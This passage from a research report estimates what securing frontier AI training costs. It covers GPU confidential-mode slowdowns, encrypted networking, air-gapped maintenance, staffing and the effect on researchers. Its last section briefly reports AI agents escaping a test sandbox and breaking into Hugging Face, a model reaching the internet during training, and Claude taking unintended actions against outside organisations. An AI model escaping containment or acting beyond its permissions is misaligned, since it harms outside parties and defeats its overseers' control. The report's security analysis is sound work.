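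Confidential mode lengthened each training step of a 41-billion-parameter model by 13%, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, when the model used 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers, the step lengthened by 24%, from 14.5 to 18 seconds. A 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, slowed by 11%.

The paper's summary reports that encryption slows training by 10% to 13%, but that range leaves out the 8-bit result. That result may be unusual, since 8-bit training is meant to be faster than 16-bit training but was slower here even without encryption. Still, Asad and Grunseid expect encryption to slow training more at lower precision, because lower precision reduces the computation but not the traffic between GPUs.

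They attribute the whole slowdown in training to encrypted exchanges between GPUs, but their own bandwidth test suggests this is only part of the explanation. When four GPUs added up their data, encryption reduced the rate from 185 to 156 GB/s. (The paper gives this as a 10% drop, but it is 16%.) That makes s about 1.19, so for the step to take 13% longer, exposed communication would have to take up about 70% of the original step. Such a high share is unlikely, so fixed delays probably account for some of the slowdown.

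Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured larger slowdowns. They work for Tinfoil, which sells inference in confidential mode. They fine-tuned one model on eight Hopper-generation H200 GPUs and another on eight Blackwell-generation B300s. Each result compares one run in confidential mode with one run without it.

Full fine-tuning lost 18% of its throughput on the H200s and 21% on the B300s. LoRA, which trains only small additions to the model, lost 32% on the H200s and 30% on the B300s. A LoRA step involves less computation but much of the same coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of its time.

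When throughput falls, training time rises by a larger percentage. If a cluster does 21% less work per hour, the same job takes 27% longer (1/0.79 ≈ 1.27).

The H200 result is surprising because Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic in this mode. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 9 to 13 microseconds to each small exchange between H200s, and 10 to 15 microseconds between B300s, which do encrypt NVLink traffic. They conclude that most of this delay comes from the GPU's firmware preparing each exchange, not from the encryption. A lab that turned off NVLink encryption but kept the rest of confidential mode might therefore save little time.

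### An emulated result and an early prototype

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the worst published slowdowns. It covers training in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs average their gradients. With four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model by current standards.

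NVIDIA had not released the drivers for its encryption between GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary computing cores. To check the method, they compared it with a real H100 in confidential mode. The times for language models differed by 1.3% on average, and those for image models by up to 16%. But that check used a single GPU, so it could not validate their results for traffic between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown.

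Their analysis does explain how software encryption can become so slow. The GPUs pass gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, each average takes 2(n − 1) rounds, and in every round each GPU encrypts one piece and decrypts another. Counting the authentication tags separately does not change the number of pieces. If a step involves k averages, each GPU performs

4k(n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions. GPT-2-XL needed 142 averages per step, which comes to 1,704 operations with four GPUs. ResNet-50, an image model, needed only five averages and 60 operations.

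Without encryption, communication took up at most 2.6% of the GPT-2-XL step. By the formula, s would have to be about 1,560 to make the step 41.6 times as long, but it was 1.19 in the B200 bandwidth test. The emulation is therefore a reason not to encrypt this traffic in software, but a poor guide to GPUs with encryption hardware in their links.

At the other extreme, people often cite an older paper, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023), which reported an overhead below 5% for ITX, the Graphcore design that does not trust the host. One of the researchers worked for Graphcore, which made the chip. They trained small image models on a single chip, and the prototype did not encrypt links between chips, so the result doesn't measure the overhead of encrypting those links.

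The overhead was 3% for the largest model, which took 1,123 seconds instead of 1,089, but 58% for the smallest. Most of the extra time was spent setting up and closing the protected environment, which happens once per job. Encrypting data during the run accounted for only 4% of the extra time. Dedicated circuits can thus encrypt the host link with very little slowdown.

The table converts all the training results to extra time.

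| Study | Hardware | Workload | Extra time | GPU-to-GPU encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 4,060% | Emulated |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 GPUs | GPT-2-XL, larger messages | 203% | Emulated |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13% | Yes |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 24% | Yes |
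| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Mixture of experts | 11% | Yes |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% | No |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200s | Gemma 31B, LoRA | 48% | No |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% | Yes |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300s | Llama 70B, LoRA | 42% | Yes |
| Vaswani and colleagues | 1 Graphcore chip | ResNet-110 | 3% | No |

### Why the results differ so widely

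Message size matters a great deal. On the B300s, large transfers kept 89% of their bandwidth, while every exchange paid the fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds. Taking 12 microseconds as typical, an exchange that lasts t microseconds without encryption slows by about

s = 1/0.89 + 12/t

Encryption slows a 2,000-microsecond exchange by a factor of 1.13 and a 20-microsecond exchange by a factor of 1.72. Asad and Grunseid found an even larger effect on the smallest messages, whose delay rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

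Combining small messages reduces the slowdown from encryption. When Lee and colleagues raised the amount of gradient data per message, the number of transfers for GPT-2-XL fell from 145 to 9 and the total encryption overhead fell by about 90%. With four GPUs, a training step still took three times as long as without encryption. Larger messages also leave less time to overlap communication with computation, because a GPU has to finish more of its computation before it can start sending.

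Blackwell GPUs also send more data in confidential mode, because it turns off the switches' ability to add up gradients in transit.

Another source of delay is the commands, called kernel launches, that the host sends to start operations on a GPU. A training step can involve thousands of them. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per launch without protection, 15.7 with it, and about 31 when all eight GPUs were in one protected group. At 31 microseconds each, 5,000 launches take about 0.16 seconds. If the GPUs had to wait for all of them, that would be 1% of the 14-second step in the 16-bit test and 7% of the 2.2-second step in the mixture-of-experts test.

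Software can avoid most of these delays by recording a sequence of launches and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test of text generation with about 181 launches per step, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

Data loads slowly in confidential mode because the host encrypts it in software. Asad and Grunseid report 3.5 to about 10 GB/s per GPU, compared with 51.6 GB/s without protection. Adding processor threads did not help, since only about one processor core at a time could encrypt data for each GPU.

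Encrypting the training data hardly slows training on text, because a million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, is only 4 MB/s. Images are larger, and encrypting them on the host took 6% to 9% of the step time in Lee and colleagues' two-GPU image tests. To save a 15 TB checkpoint from 1,000 GPUs, each GPU would have to send 15 GB, which would take 1.5 to 4.3 seconds at transfer rates of 3.5 to 10 GB/s. Encryption would take far more time if a lab moved parts of the model between GPU and host memory at every step.

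Some reported slowdowns come from software not adapted to confidential mode. Inference programs normally let the GPU start on the next token while they fetch the previous one. In confidential mode, the fetch can block the program and leave the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid found that this reduced throughput by 34% to 39% on a single GPU. With corrected software, a different model on the same type of GPU generally lost only about 1%.

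Timing measurements can also be misleading. Many programs try several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, but confidential mode disables the precise timers they use, so they may choose a slow version. In one early run, a GPU left in a bad state by a previous job made a 2% slowdown look like 16%. Rebooting between tests fixed the problem.

### What NVIDIA's 98% refers to

NVIDIA, which sells the GPUs, advertises that confidential mode delivers "up to 98%" of normal performance, but this claim is about inference, not training. It tested the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on a B300 server, using software it had helped adapt to confidential mode. It measured a throughput loss of between 1% and 7.5%, depending on prompt length and how many requests ran at once. "Up to 98%" therefore describes a good case, and a lab planning capacity should consider the whole range.

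Losses were larger in other tests of inference. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that throughput fell by 17.7% for one model and 21.1% for another. *EnclaveX* (2026) gives overheads of 35% to 62.8% in tokens per second on an H200. Verma and Drean found that confidential mode raised the delay between tokens by about 1% with well-adapted software and by more than 100% in the worst case with unadapted software. Because these tests used different models, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the software alone.

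Inference speed still affects training costs because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts. Verma and Drean warn against relying on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference by predicting several tokens ahead and checking them together. On a single Blackwell GPU, it roughly tripled the encryption overhead, from 21–26% to about 70%.

A lab can also divide the model in a way that creates less traffic. When Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs instead of eight, the slowdown from confidential mode fell from about 3% to 1.5%, and the four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight. Labs have less room to do this in training, since a large model and its optimizer state may not fit on fewer GPUs.

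### Encryption between servers

All the training tests above ran within one server. A large run also uses the scale-out fabric between servers, where confidential mode could slow training much more. Asad and Grunseid did not measure this traffic, but they report that confidential mode blocks network cards from reading GPU memory directly. The data must pass through the host processors at both ends, using the same slow encrypted path as data loading.

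If that path carries 10 GB/s and each GPU has a 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) network card, then s is at least 5. If exposed communication between servers takes 15% of the step, the step would grow by 60%. Lee and colleagues also expect the host's encryption to become the main bottleneck once training extends beyond one server. The TDISP standard could restore direct access once the GPU, the network card and the host all support it.

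A lab could instead leave confidential mode off and let the network cards encrypt the traffic in hardware. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (2024) cites a test in which IPsec ran ten times as fast in a card's hardware as in software.

The best recent figure comes from a vendor. In Chelsio's *Accelerated Inline IPsec Communication with T7* (2026), the company's own card received up to 183 Gb/s of IPsec traffic and sent up to 176 Gb/s over a 200 Gb/s port. Chelsio does not give a result without encryption, but its settings allow an estimate. Each packet carried at most 1,424 bytes of data and took up about 1,538 bytes on the cable, so the port could deliver at most

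200 × 1,424 / 1,538 = 185 Gb/s

of useful data. The card was thus receiving at almost full speed. However, the test used ordinary network connections, while training clusters mostly use RDMA.

Results for encrypted RDMA are older or less complete. Encrypted RDMA has reached nearly 86 Gb/s on NVIDIA's 100 Gb/s BlueField-2 card. NVIDIA's *DOCA SDK Documentation* warns that bandwidth may be limited when this card or the ConnectX-6 Dx carries a lot of IPsec traffic at 100 Gb/s or more.

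Setting up the encryption can also go wrong. In *IPSec RDMA using Bluefield-3* and *RDMA Encryption on BlueField-3*, two threads on NVIDIA's developer forum, users of that card reported much worse performance while their RDMA packets still appeared in plaintext. In *IPSec RDMA using ConnectX-6 DX*, a reply to a similar complaint mentions a driver bug that has since been fixed. These are individual reports, but a lab should capture packets on the cable to check that its traffic is encrypted.

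At 400 Gb/s and above, product claims are easier to find than measurements. NVIDIA (2021) lists hardware IPsec and MACsec encryption on its 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7 card. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) presents a way to use MACsec for RDMA in AI clusters. Google and Intel covered "line rate encryption" with PSP in a session at Netdev, a Linux networking conference. A lab would need to measure each of these on its own traffic.

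Latency figures are even scarcer, and Chelsio gives none. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) describes RDMA's normal delay as on the scale of microseconds, so even one extra microsecond could noticeably slow small messages. At 400 Gb/s, waiting for a whole 4,096-byte packet to arrive before checking its tag takes only 0.08 microseconds, so any noticeable delay would come from the card's own processing.

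### From eight accelerators to 100,000

The largest of these training tests used eight GPUs on one server, so none of them measured how much encryption would slow a run on thousands of accelerators. A small delay can grow with the size of the cluster. In a ring of 1,000 accelerators, each average takes 1,998 rounds. If encryption adds 12 microseconds to every round, it adds about 24 milliseconds per average, or 2.4 seconds for 100 averages. That would lengthen a 10-second step by 24% if none of the delay overlapped with computation.

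Arranging the accelerators in a tree can avoid most of this delay. Data from 1,000 accelerators can reach the top of a tree in about 10 rounds and return in another 10, so the same 100 averages would add only 24 milliseconds. But in the four-GPU emulation by Lee and colleagues, a tree was slower than a ring because the GPUs in the middle had to encrypt and decrypt more data. The best arrangement for a small cluster may not be the best for a large one, so a lab should test several with encryption on.

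Even a small percentage is expensive at this scale. A run on 100,000 accelerators for 90 days uses

100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million accelerator-hours.

The table shows what longer steps would add. The last two rows use the increases measured for the 16-bit model on eight B200s and for full fine-tuning on eight B300s, on the assumption that the increases would be the same on a much larger cluster.

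| Increase in step time | Extra accelerator-hours | Delay with 100,000 accelerators | Extra accelerators needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3 million | 1.8 days | 2,000 |
| 5% | 10.8 million | 4.5 days | 5,000 |
| 10% | 21.6 million | 9 days | 10,000 |
| 13% | 28.1 million | 11.7 days | 13,000 |
| 27% | 58.3 million | 24.3 days | 27,000 |

At an assumed price of $2 per accelerator-hour, a 10% increase would cost about $43 million. Asad and Grunseid found that GPUs draw less power while they wait, so the electricity bill should rise by less than 10%. The last column leaves out any communication delays that the extra accelerators would add, so the real numbers would probably be somewhat higher.

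## What does isolation cost in upkeep and researchers' time?

Isolation mainly takes up people's time, unlike encryption, which mainly takes up acceler
time. Staff have to bring in every software update, repair machines without the manufacturer's remote help and escort visitors. Researchers lose access to the web and some of their usual tools. No developer appears to have published a record of running a large training cluster behind an air gap, so the estimates below combine logs from ordinary clusters with the rules in the SL5 draft.

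### Packages, patches and licences

On a connected cluster, a researcher can download a Python package with one command. On an isolated cluster, the same command fetches the package from a mirror, a local copy of a public repository. Staff outside the isolated network download new versions, check the publishers' signatures and send the files through the staging area. Most packages depend on others, so if any required package is missing from the mirror, the installation fails and the researcher waits for the next transfer.

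Security patches take the same route. Suppose, for illustration, that transfers happen once a week, screening takes two days, testing takes five, and the lab installs updates during a maintenance stop every two weeks. A patch waits 3.5 days on average for a transfer and 7 days for a stop, so staff install it

3.5 + 2 + 5 + 7 = 17.5 days

after its release. A special transfer and a day of testing could cut this to two or three days for an urgent patch. Some delay is tolerable because attackers on the internet cannot reach the flaw directly. But an intruder who is already inside can read a public description of the flaw and has more than two weeks to use it.

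The lab can't write its own fixes for accelerator firmware, which is some of the most sensitive code. Under the SL5 draft, accelerators in an enclave accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. If a firmware bug crashes one lab's training runs, the manufacturer has to fix it without logging in to see the fault.

Some equipment also contacts its maker to confirm that the owner has a valid licence. Cisco's *Modern Air-Gapped Mission-Critical Networks* (2026) describes two offline alternatives for the company's routers. One requires a single manual exchange with Cisco's licensing system and typically lasts three years, while the other lasts as long as the hardware without renewal. A lab needs a similar arrangement for every licensed product in the cluster, since one expired licence can stop a run.

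### One repair from a training log

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) contains an unusually detailed failure log from a connected cluster. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, helped run the cluster's 63 servers, each with eight B200 GPUs. Sixty of them trained a 102-billion-parameter model in late 2025, and the other three were spares.

On October 20, after almost 158 hours of continuous training, a GPU in server 71 had an NVLink error and its host could no longer reach it. The whole job had to restart from its last checkpoint. The server failed twice more in November.

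Lablup's figures give the typical cost of such a failure. An abnormal stop lost 0.98 hours of work on average. When staff restarted the job by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours. With 480 GPUs in use, that makes

480 × (0.98 + 3.3) ≈ 2,050 GPU-hours.

If isolation made the repair two hours longer and the job had to wait for it, the failure would waste another 960 GPU-hours, an increase of 47%. With a spare server ready, the job could restart without waiting, and the extra two hours would idle only the eight GPUs in the broken server, wasting 16 GPU-hours.

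Having spares on site is not always enough. Lablup's three spares were often busy with smaller jobs, partly because staff used such jobs to keep slow servers out of the main run. In another incident, staff replaced faulty hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licences, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the cluster and automatic restarts failed for hours. The operators then switched to floating licences, which any machine can use. An isolated lab could do the same only if the licence server was inside its network.

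### Failures per day on 100,000 accelerators

Meta's training of Llama 3, which it described in 2024, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. If failures increase in proportion to the number of accelerators, a cluster of 100,000 would have

419 / (54 × 16,384) × 100,000 ≈ 47 per day,

or about one every half hour. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate for network links alone: even if each link lasted five years on average, the first failure would probably come within half an hour. The table compares these figures with Lablup's newer data, scaled up in the same way.

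| Basis | Original record | Failures per day at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, all interruptions | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | 47 |
| Network links only | One failure per link every 5 years | 55 |
| Lablup, logged failures | 17 in 55 days on 504 GPUs | 61 |
| Lablup, runs that ended abnormally | 23 in 1,294 hours on 480 GPUs | 89 |

Extrapolating from Lablup's 504 GPUs to a cluster 200 times larger is risky, but the results are of the same order of magnitude as Meta's. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 38,236 explicit failures in three months, about one every three minutes, to a ByteDance system on 9,600 GPUs. That count is much higher and harder to believe. The system also reportedly spent 97% of its time on productive training, so the count probably covers more machines than that one run.

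The next table is based on the lowest estimate, 47 failures a day, and on the assumption that isolation adds two hours to every repair. The cluster can do at most 2.4 million accelerator-hours of work a day.

| What waits for the repair | Accelerator-hours lost per day | Share of the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The failed server, with 8 accelerators | 750 | 0.03% |
| A whole rack, with 72 accelerators | 6,800 | 0.3% |
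| The whole run, after 1 failure in 100 | 94,000 | 3.9% |

If the whole run waited after every failure, isolation would add 94 hours of delay a day, and training would never progress. The actual delay therefore depends almost entirely on how often the run can continue without the broken part.

A cluster this large would need fast replacement even without isolation. *FFTrainer* (2025) explains that ordinary restarts are slow because a common communication library waits ten minutes before it reports a failure, and reconnecting 2,048 GPUs has taken about 1,000 seconds. With a failure every half hour, a cluster that restarted everything each time would spend most of its time recovering. Labs therefore already have a strong reason to build software that swaps in a spare automatically, and it can work just as well behind an air gap.

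### Spare parts and returns

The average number of servers out of service is

servers out = failures per day × days per repair.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, a cluster with 12,500 servers of eight accelerators would have 8 to 21 failures a day. If each repair took two extra hours, fewer than two more servers would be out of service at any time, on average. If each took two extra weeks, for example to order and inspect a replacement part, about 120 to 290 more would be out of service, or up to 2.3% of the cluster.

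A lab can avoid most of the long repair delay by keeping spares on site and inspecting them in advance. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Inspecting spares before anything breaks takes as much labour as inspecting them after a failure, but it does not hold up the repair.

NIST's security catalogue requires an organisation to remove protected data from failed equipment before sending it away for repair. A broken drive may be impossible to wipe, so high-security sites often destroy it. A GPU's main memory loses its contents without power, but the board also has permanent memory for firmware. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard has no specific rule on returning accelerators, so a cautious lab might keep all its failed ones.

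A lab that destroyed failed parts on site instead of returning them would give up warranty replacements. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that GPU and memory faults caused 47% of the Llama 3 interruptions, equivalent to about 22 a day at 100,000 accelerators. Assuming that half of those faults required a new GPU and that each GPU cost $40,000, the lab would spend about $40 million on replacements in 90 days. It could reduce the bill by agreeing with the manufacturer in advance that destroying a part on site counts as returning it, although the manufacturer then couldn't find out why the part failed.

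### Finding faults without the maker's engineers

Fixing complicated faults often requires people from several companies. When Lablup's cluster first grew to its full size, loading data at the start of a run took more than eight hours. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four servers. Five organisations, including NVIDIA and the storage supplier, compared their measurements on one timeline. They found that the software was sending the storage system many small, scattered requests instead of a few large ones. After they fixed this, loading took less than eight minutes.

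An isolated lab could get similar help by vetting the suppliers' engineers and bringing them on site, or by exporting the measurements. Exporting all of them from a weight enclave would be difficult. Lablup's 63 servers produced 126 GB of monitoring data in 55 days. At the same rate per server, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce about 455 GB a day. Exporting that would require a steady 42 Mb/s, well above the 1 Mb/s bandwidth cap used as an example earlier. Compression would help, but staff would still have to choose what to send and check it for hidden data.

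Slow parts are harder to find than broken ones because they may not produce an error message. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which slow parts affected 59% of large jobs, delaying them by 35% on average. NVIDIA's confidential mode makes slow parts even harder to find because it turns off the GPU's performance counters, which record how busy each part of the chip is. The counters are off because an intruder could use them to infer what the chip is processing. A developer mode turns them back on but gives up some protection, so it is suitable only for test data that isn't sensitive.

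Measurements from the host can replace some of the data the counters would provide. When the GPU in server 71 failed, the number of signals that devices sent to the host's processor fell by more than two-thirds, while the numbers on the other servers stayed steady. But no single measurement changed noticeably in every type of failure.

A few faulty chips produce wrong results without crashing. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of the Llama 3 interruptions to this silent corruption, and that Google expected a case every week or two while training Gemini. In an isolated lab, such errors could also be sabotage. The manufacturer can best tell a defect from tampering, but would normally need the chip to do so.

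A replacement GPU also has to pass attestation before it can join the run. If the lab's offline copy of NVIDIA's reference values does not yet include the new part's firmware, the verifier will reject a genuine GPU until staff import an update.

Suppliers are starting to offer support tools that run on air-gapped networks. Cisco promotes a local AI system that troubleshoots network faults using the customer's own data and Cisco's stored support knowledge. Cisco claims the local system works as fast as its cloud version but gives no measurements. Such tools would probably help less with new faults, like Lablup's loading problem, than with familiar ones.

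### Buildings, guards and escorts

Thiergart and colleagues give no prices for building or accrediting a Red Zone. The closest public figure is in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, by MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI estimates that the materials for enclosures, sensors, jamming and related protections would cost less than 1% of the price of the cluster. For 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $4 billion, that is less than $40 million. A Red Zone could cost far more, because the estimate excludes labour and the design is for checking how someone else uses AI chips.

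Staffing is easier to estimate. The SL5 draft requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. If someone works 1,800 hours a year, keeping two posts filled around the clock takes

2 × 8,760 / 1,800 ≈ 10 people

for each zone. The rule might instead mean only that nobody may be inside alone, which would cost much less in a data centre that is often empty. A later version should say which. Alarms also need guards close by, because the draft requires a response within five minutes where protected material is not locked in approved containers. A running cluster would probably fall under that rule, and two more guards around the clock would mean another ten people.

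Only people with SenL-5 clearance, the highest of the draft's five levels, may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Visiting technicians need an escort with that clearance the whole time, and a log of everything they do. If technicians opened 21 servers a day and spent two hours on each, escorting them would take 42 hours of work a day, enough to employ eight or nine people full time. Training cleared employees to do the repairs would remove the need for most of these escorts.

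The rule would be far more disruptive in a research office. Every desk with access to the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, so a researcher without SenL-5 clearance would apparently need an escort all day. With 200 such researchers and one escort for every ten, the office would need 20 escorts at a time. The alternative is to give everyone that clearance, which was designed for the custodians of the weights and involves interviews, intensive monitoring and rescreening every 13 months. A lower clearance for offices without an enclave would be more practical, but the draft does not include one.

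It may be difficult to find enough people who can pass the vetting. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that US government clearances take too long for AI companies and that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. She also said that few leading engineers would move to a remote data centre.

### A researcher's day

The loss of interactive coding most affects people who work directly with the weights. A researcher studying a model's inner workings often changes a few lines of code, looks at the result and changes them again. In an enclave, someone has to test and sign every version before it runs. If each attempt takes ten minutes of thought and two minutes to run, a researcher can make 40 attempts in an eight-hour day. Adding 30 minutes of testing and signing to each attempt reduces that to 11. Researchers could work on other tasks while they wait, so the real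 loss would be smaller, but they would lose their train of thought more often.

The signing also takes approvers' time. If 100 researchers each submitted ten changes a day and an approver spent five minutes on each change, approvals would take 83 hours a day, or the work of about ten people.

Researchers can avoid much of this by first testing their code on a less sensitive model in the wider SL5 Network, where the draft allows rapid experiments. That catches ordinary programming errors but doesn't help when the behaviour they want to study appears only in the strongest model.

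Everyone in a Red Zone also loses access to the web. A lab can copy documentation and research papers onto the internal network, and provide internet terminals in a nearby Black Zone for everything else. But six ten-minute trips to a terminal each day would take an hour, an eighth of the working day, and researchers could not paste anything they found into their code. Without cameras or microphones, they could not make video calls from their desks either.

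Researchers also lose outside AI tools, and the size of that loss is uncertain. AI Engineer describes a randomised study from 2025 by METR, an organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, in which experienced software developers took longer when they could use AI. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so losing them could still do harm. AI developers have an advantage over other companies because they can run their own models inside the network, but they would still lose products that depend on another company's servers unless the supplier agreed to install a copy.

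Losing web access may hinder AI research agents less than it hinders people. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to speed up the training of a small language model while cut off from the internet. In earlier tests with internet access, the agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they focused on changes that people had already proposed. In the test without access, the strongest models did far better than the rest, though none invented a fundamentally new method. This test also used newer models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the web, but it shows that strong models can do useful experiments on a small problem without it.

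None of these results measures how much an air gap slows a human research team. MATS lists "benchmarking researcher productivity" among the projects the SL5 team wants people to work on, but the team does not appear to have published any results on this.

### Lessons from classified computing

US nuclear weapons laboratories have run large supercomputers on classified networks for decades, so the basic arrangement works. However, their main simulation programs change more slowly than AI training code. Their staff expect to need clearances when they apply, and the laboratories have no commercial rival releasing a better product every few months.

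*Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argues for air-gapped AI systems over models in the cloud. Intelligence Community News' *Closing the air-gap* argues instead that intelligence agencies could gain the scale and cost savings of commercial computing by moving some analysis out of air-gapped systems and protecting it with confidential computing. That may be reasonable for analysing public information, but the weights of a frontier model are a much more valuable target.

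The agenda for NIST's July 2026 workshop included a talk by Amazon's cloud division, "Can AI live in the Walled Garden?", on how security in scientific supercomputing differs from security in AI. It also listed a talk on "AI705", the SL5 team's version of the intelligence agencies' building rules, adapted for AI data centres. A tailored standard could lower costs if it drops requirements that do not apply to a room full of servers.

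### Would isolation cost a developer its lead?

A developer that isolates its research while its rivals do not may fall behind. Suppose it is L months ahead and both sides had been progressing equally fast. If isolation slows it by a fraction s, the lead lasts

L / s months.

A six-month lead would last five years with a 10% slowdown, two and a half years with 20%, and one year with 50%. It may run out sooner if AI does much of the research, because each delay would also postpone the better models that speed up later work.

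Supporters of strong security take this objection seriously. Thiergart said in her talk that the strict separation of information typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

The main counterargument is that a theft could wipe out the developer's lead at once. A rival would match the developer's current model as soon as it got the stolen weights running, while a 20% slowdown would take years to have the same effect. Thiergart also warned that sabotage just as AI research becomes automated could put a developer permanently behind. The strength of this argument depends on how likely theft or sabotage is to succeed without isolation, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

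A lab can also make isolation less of a burden than in the examples above by preparing early. Until it decides to switch to SL5, it pays mainly for preparation, such as suitable buildings, vetted staff and a stock of parts. Starting early also leaves time to solve problems one at a time. For example, if staff object to losing remote work, a lab with two years to spare could open a secure office near where they live, while a lab that isolated itself in an emergency would probably ban remote work without offering an alternative.

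Automation helps with some repairs. In Lablup's log, the median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic restarts succeeded and 3.3 hours for manual recovery. But only 4 of 12 series of automatic restarts got training running again, and one series had 30 failed restarts in a row. Software could handle routine restarts, but the lab would still need skilled people on site for the other repairs.

Using AI for the research itself could reduce the burden further, because AI agents need no escorts, phones or home offices. But they could also produce far more code than people do. If 1,000 agents each submitted ten changes a day to an enclave, five minutes of human review per change would take 833 hours a day, the work of more than 100 full-time reviewers. A lab would have to either automate much of that review, relying on software to approve code that runs alongside the weights, or have the agents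 run most of their experiments outside the enclave on weaker models.

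## What have isolated networks in use shown, and what gets past them?

Governments run AI models on networks without internet access, but nobody appears to have publicly reported training a frontier model behind an air gap. Most of the evidence on isolation therefore comes from networks that only run finished models, and from older military and industrial networks that intruders reached.

### Finished models on classified networks

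In May 2024, Microsoft opened an AI service for US intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reported that the company worked on it for 18 months and overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. About 10,000 people could in theory use the service. Its model, based on GPT-4, could read files but not learn from them. Microsoft chose this design so that the model could not learn a secret from one person's question and reveal it to someone else.

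The air gap in this service protected the government's data more than it protected the model. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4 to the public from connected servers at the same time, so a thief who wanted the weights could have tried those servers. The service also ran a static model, so it didn't need the constant code changes that a training cluster does.

Other companies run clouds for classified work. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, reports that Oracle has 10 cloud regions dedicated to the US government and its customers. These regions handle data ranging from public to Top Secret, so only some of them are on classified networks. Oracle says they support AI services, but these may not include training.

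On May 1, 2026, the War Department, as the US government now calls the Defense Department, announced the largest expansion so far. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle agreed to deploy AI on its networks at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and the more restricted Impact Level 7. The announcement covers operational use of the companies' technology and does not mention training.

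Three months earlier, Anthropic was the only AI company with models available in classified settings, and only through other firms, according to iTnews' *Pentagon pushing AI companies to expand on classified networks*. The department then fell out with Anthropic over limits on how the military could use its models, and began replacing them. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. Michael called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. An isolated network can replace one imported model with another, but the change took months.

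An official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's GenAI.mil platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email. This is one person's impression, and an air gap was probably not the cause, because GenAI.mil also serves unclassified work. An isolated lab could build such connections inside its own network.

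### Plans for isolated training

The Pentagon has also discussed letting AI companies train models on classified data. Under the plan, described in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a company would bring a copy of its model into an accredited data centre and train it further there. The department would own the data, and company staff would rarely have access to it. The department planned to test the models on unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. Even if this goes ahead, the original training, which needs the largest cluster, will have happened elsewhere.

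The SL5 team's prototype is closer to the subject. On its MATS page, the team promises a prototype SL5 data centre "this year together with frontier AI labs". The planned work includes visiting the site to test its physical protections, building the air gap and designing simple custom hardware where no suitable product exists. Mock facilities like the ones the team is building can show whether shielding, doors and transfer procedures work, without putting real weights at risk. They are less useful for learning how often a run on 100,000 accelerators would stop. The team does not appear to have published any results yet.

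Highly secure centres for running finished models are also mostly still proposals. RAND published its design for one in August 2026. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want the US government and industry to run a small pilot to find out whether such measures are feasible and what they cost. The Institute for Security and Technology expects AI to automate much of AI research before any lab reaches SL5 if the current path continues.

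### Configured to be offline

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested escaped a sandbox, a confined software environment, and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On September 20, a configuration mistake let another OpenAI model reach the internet during training, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reported that Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude took unintended actions against outside organisations.

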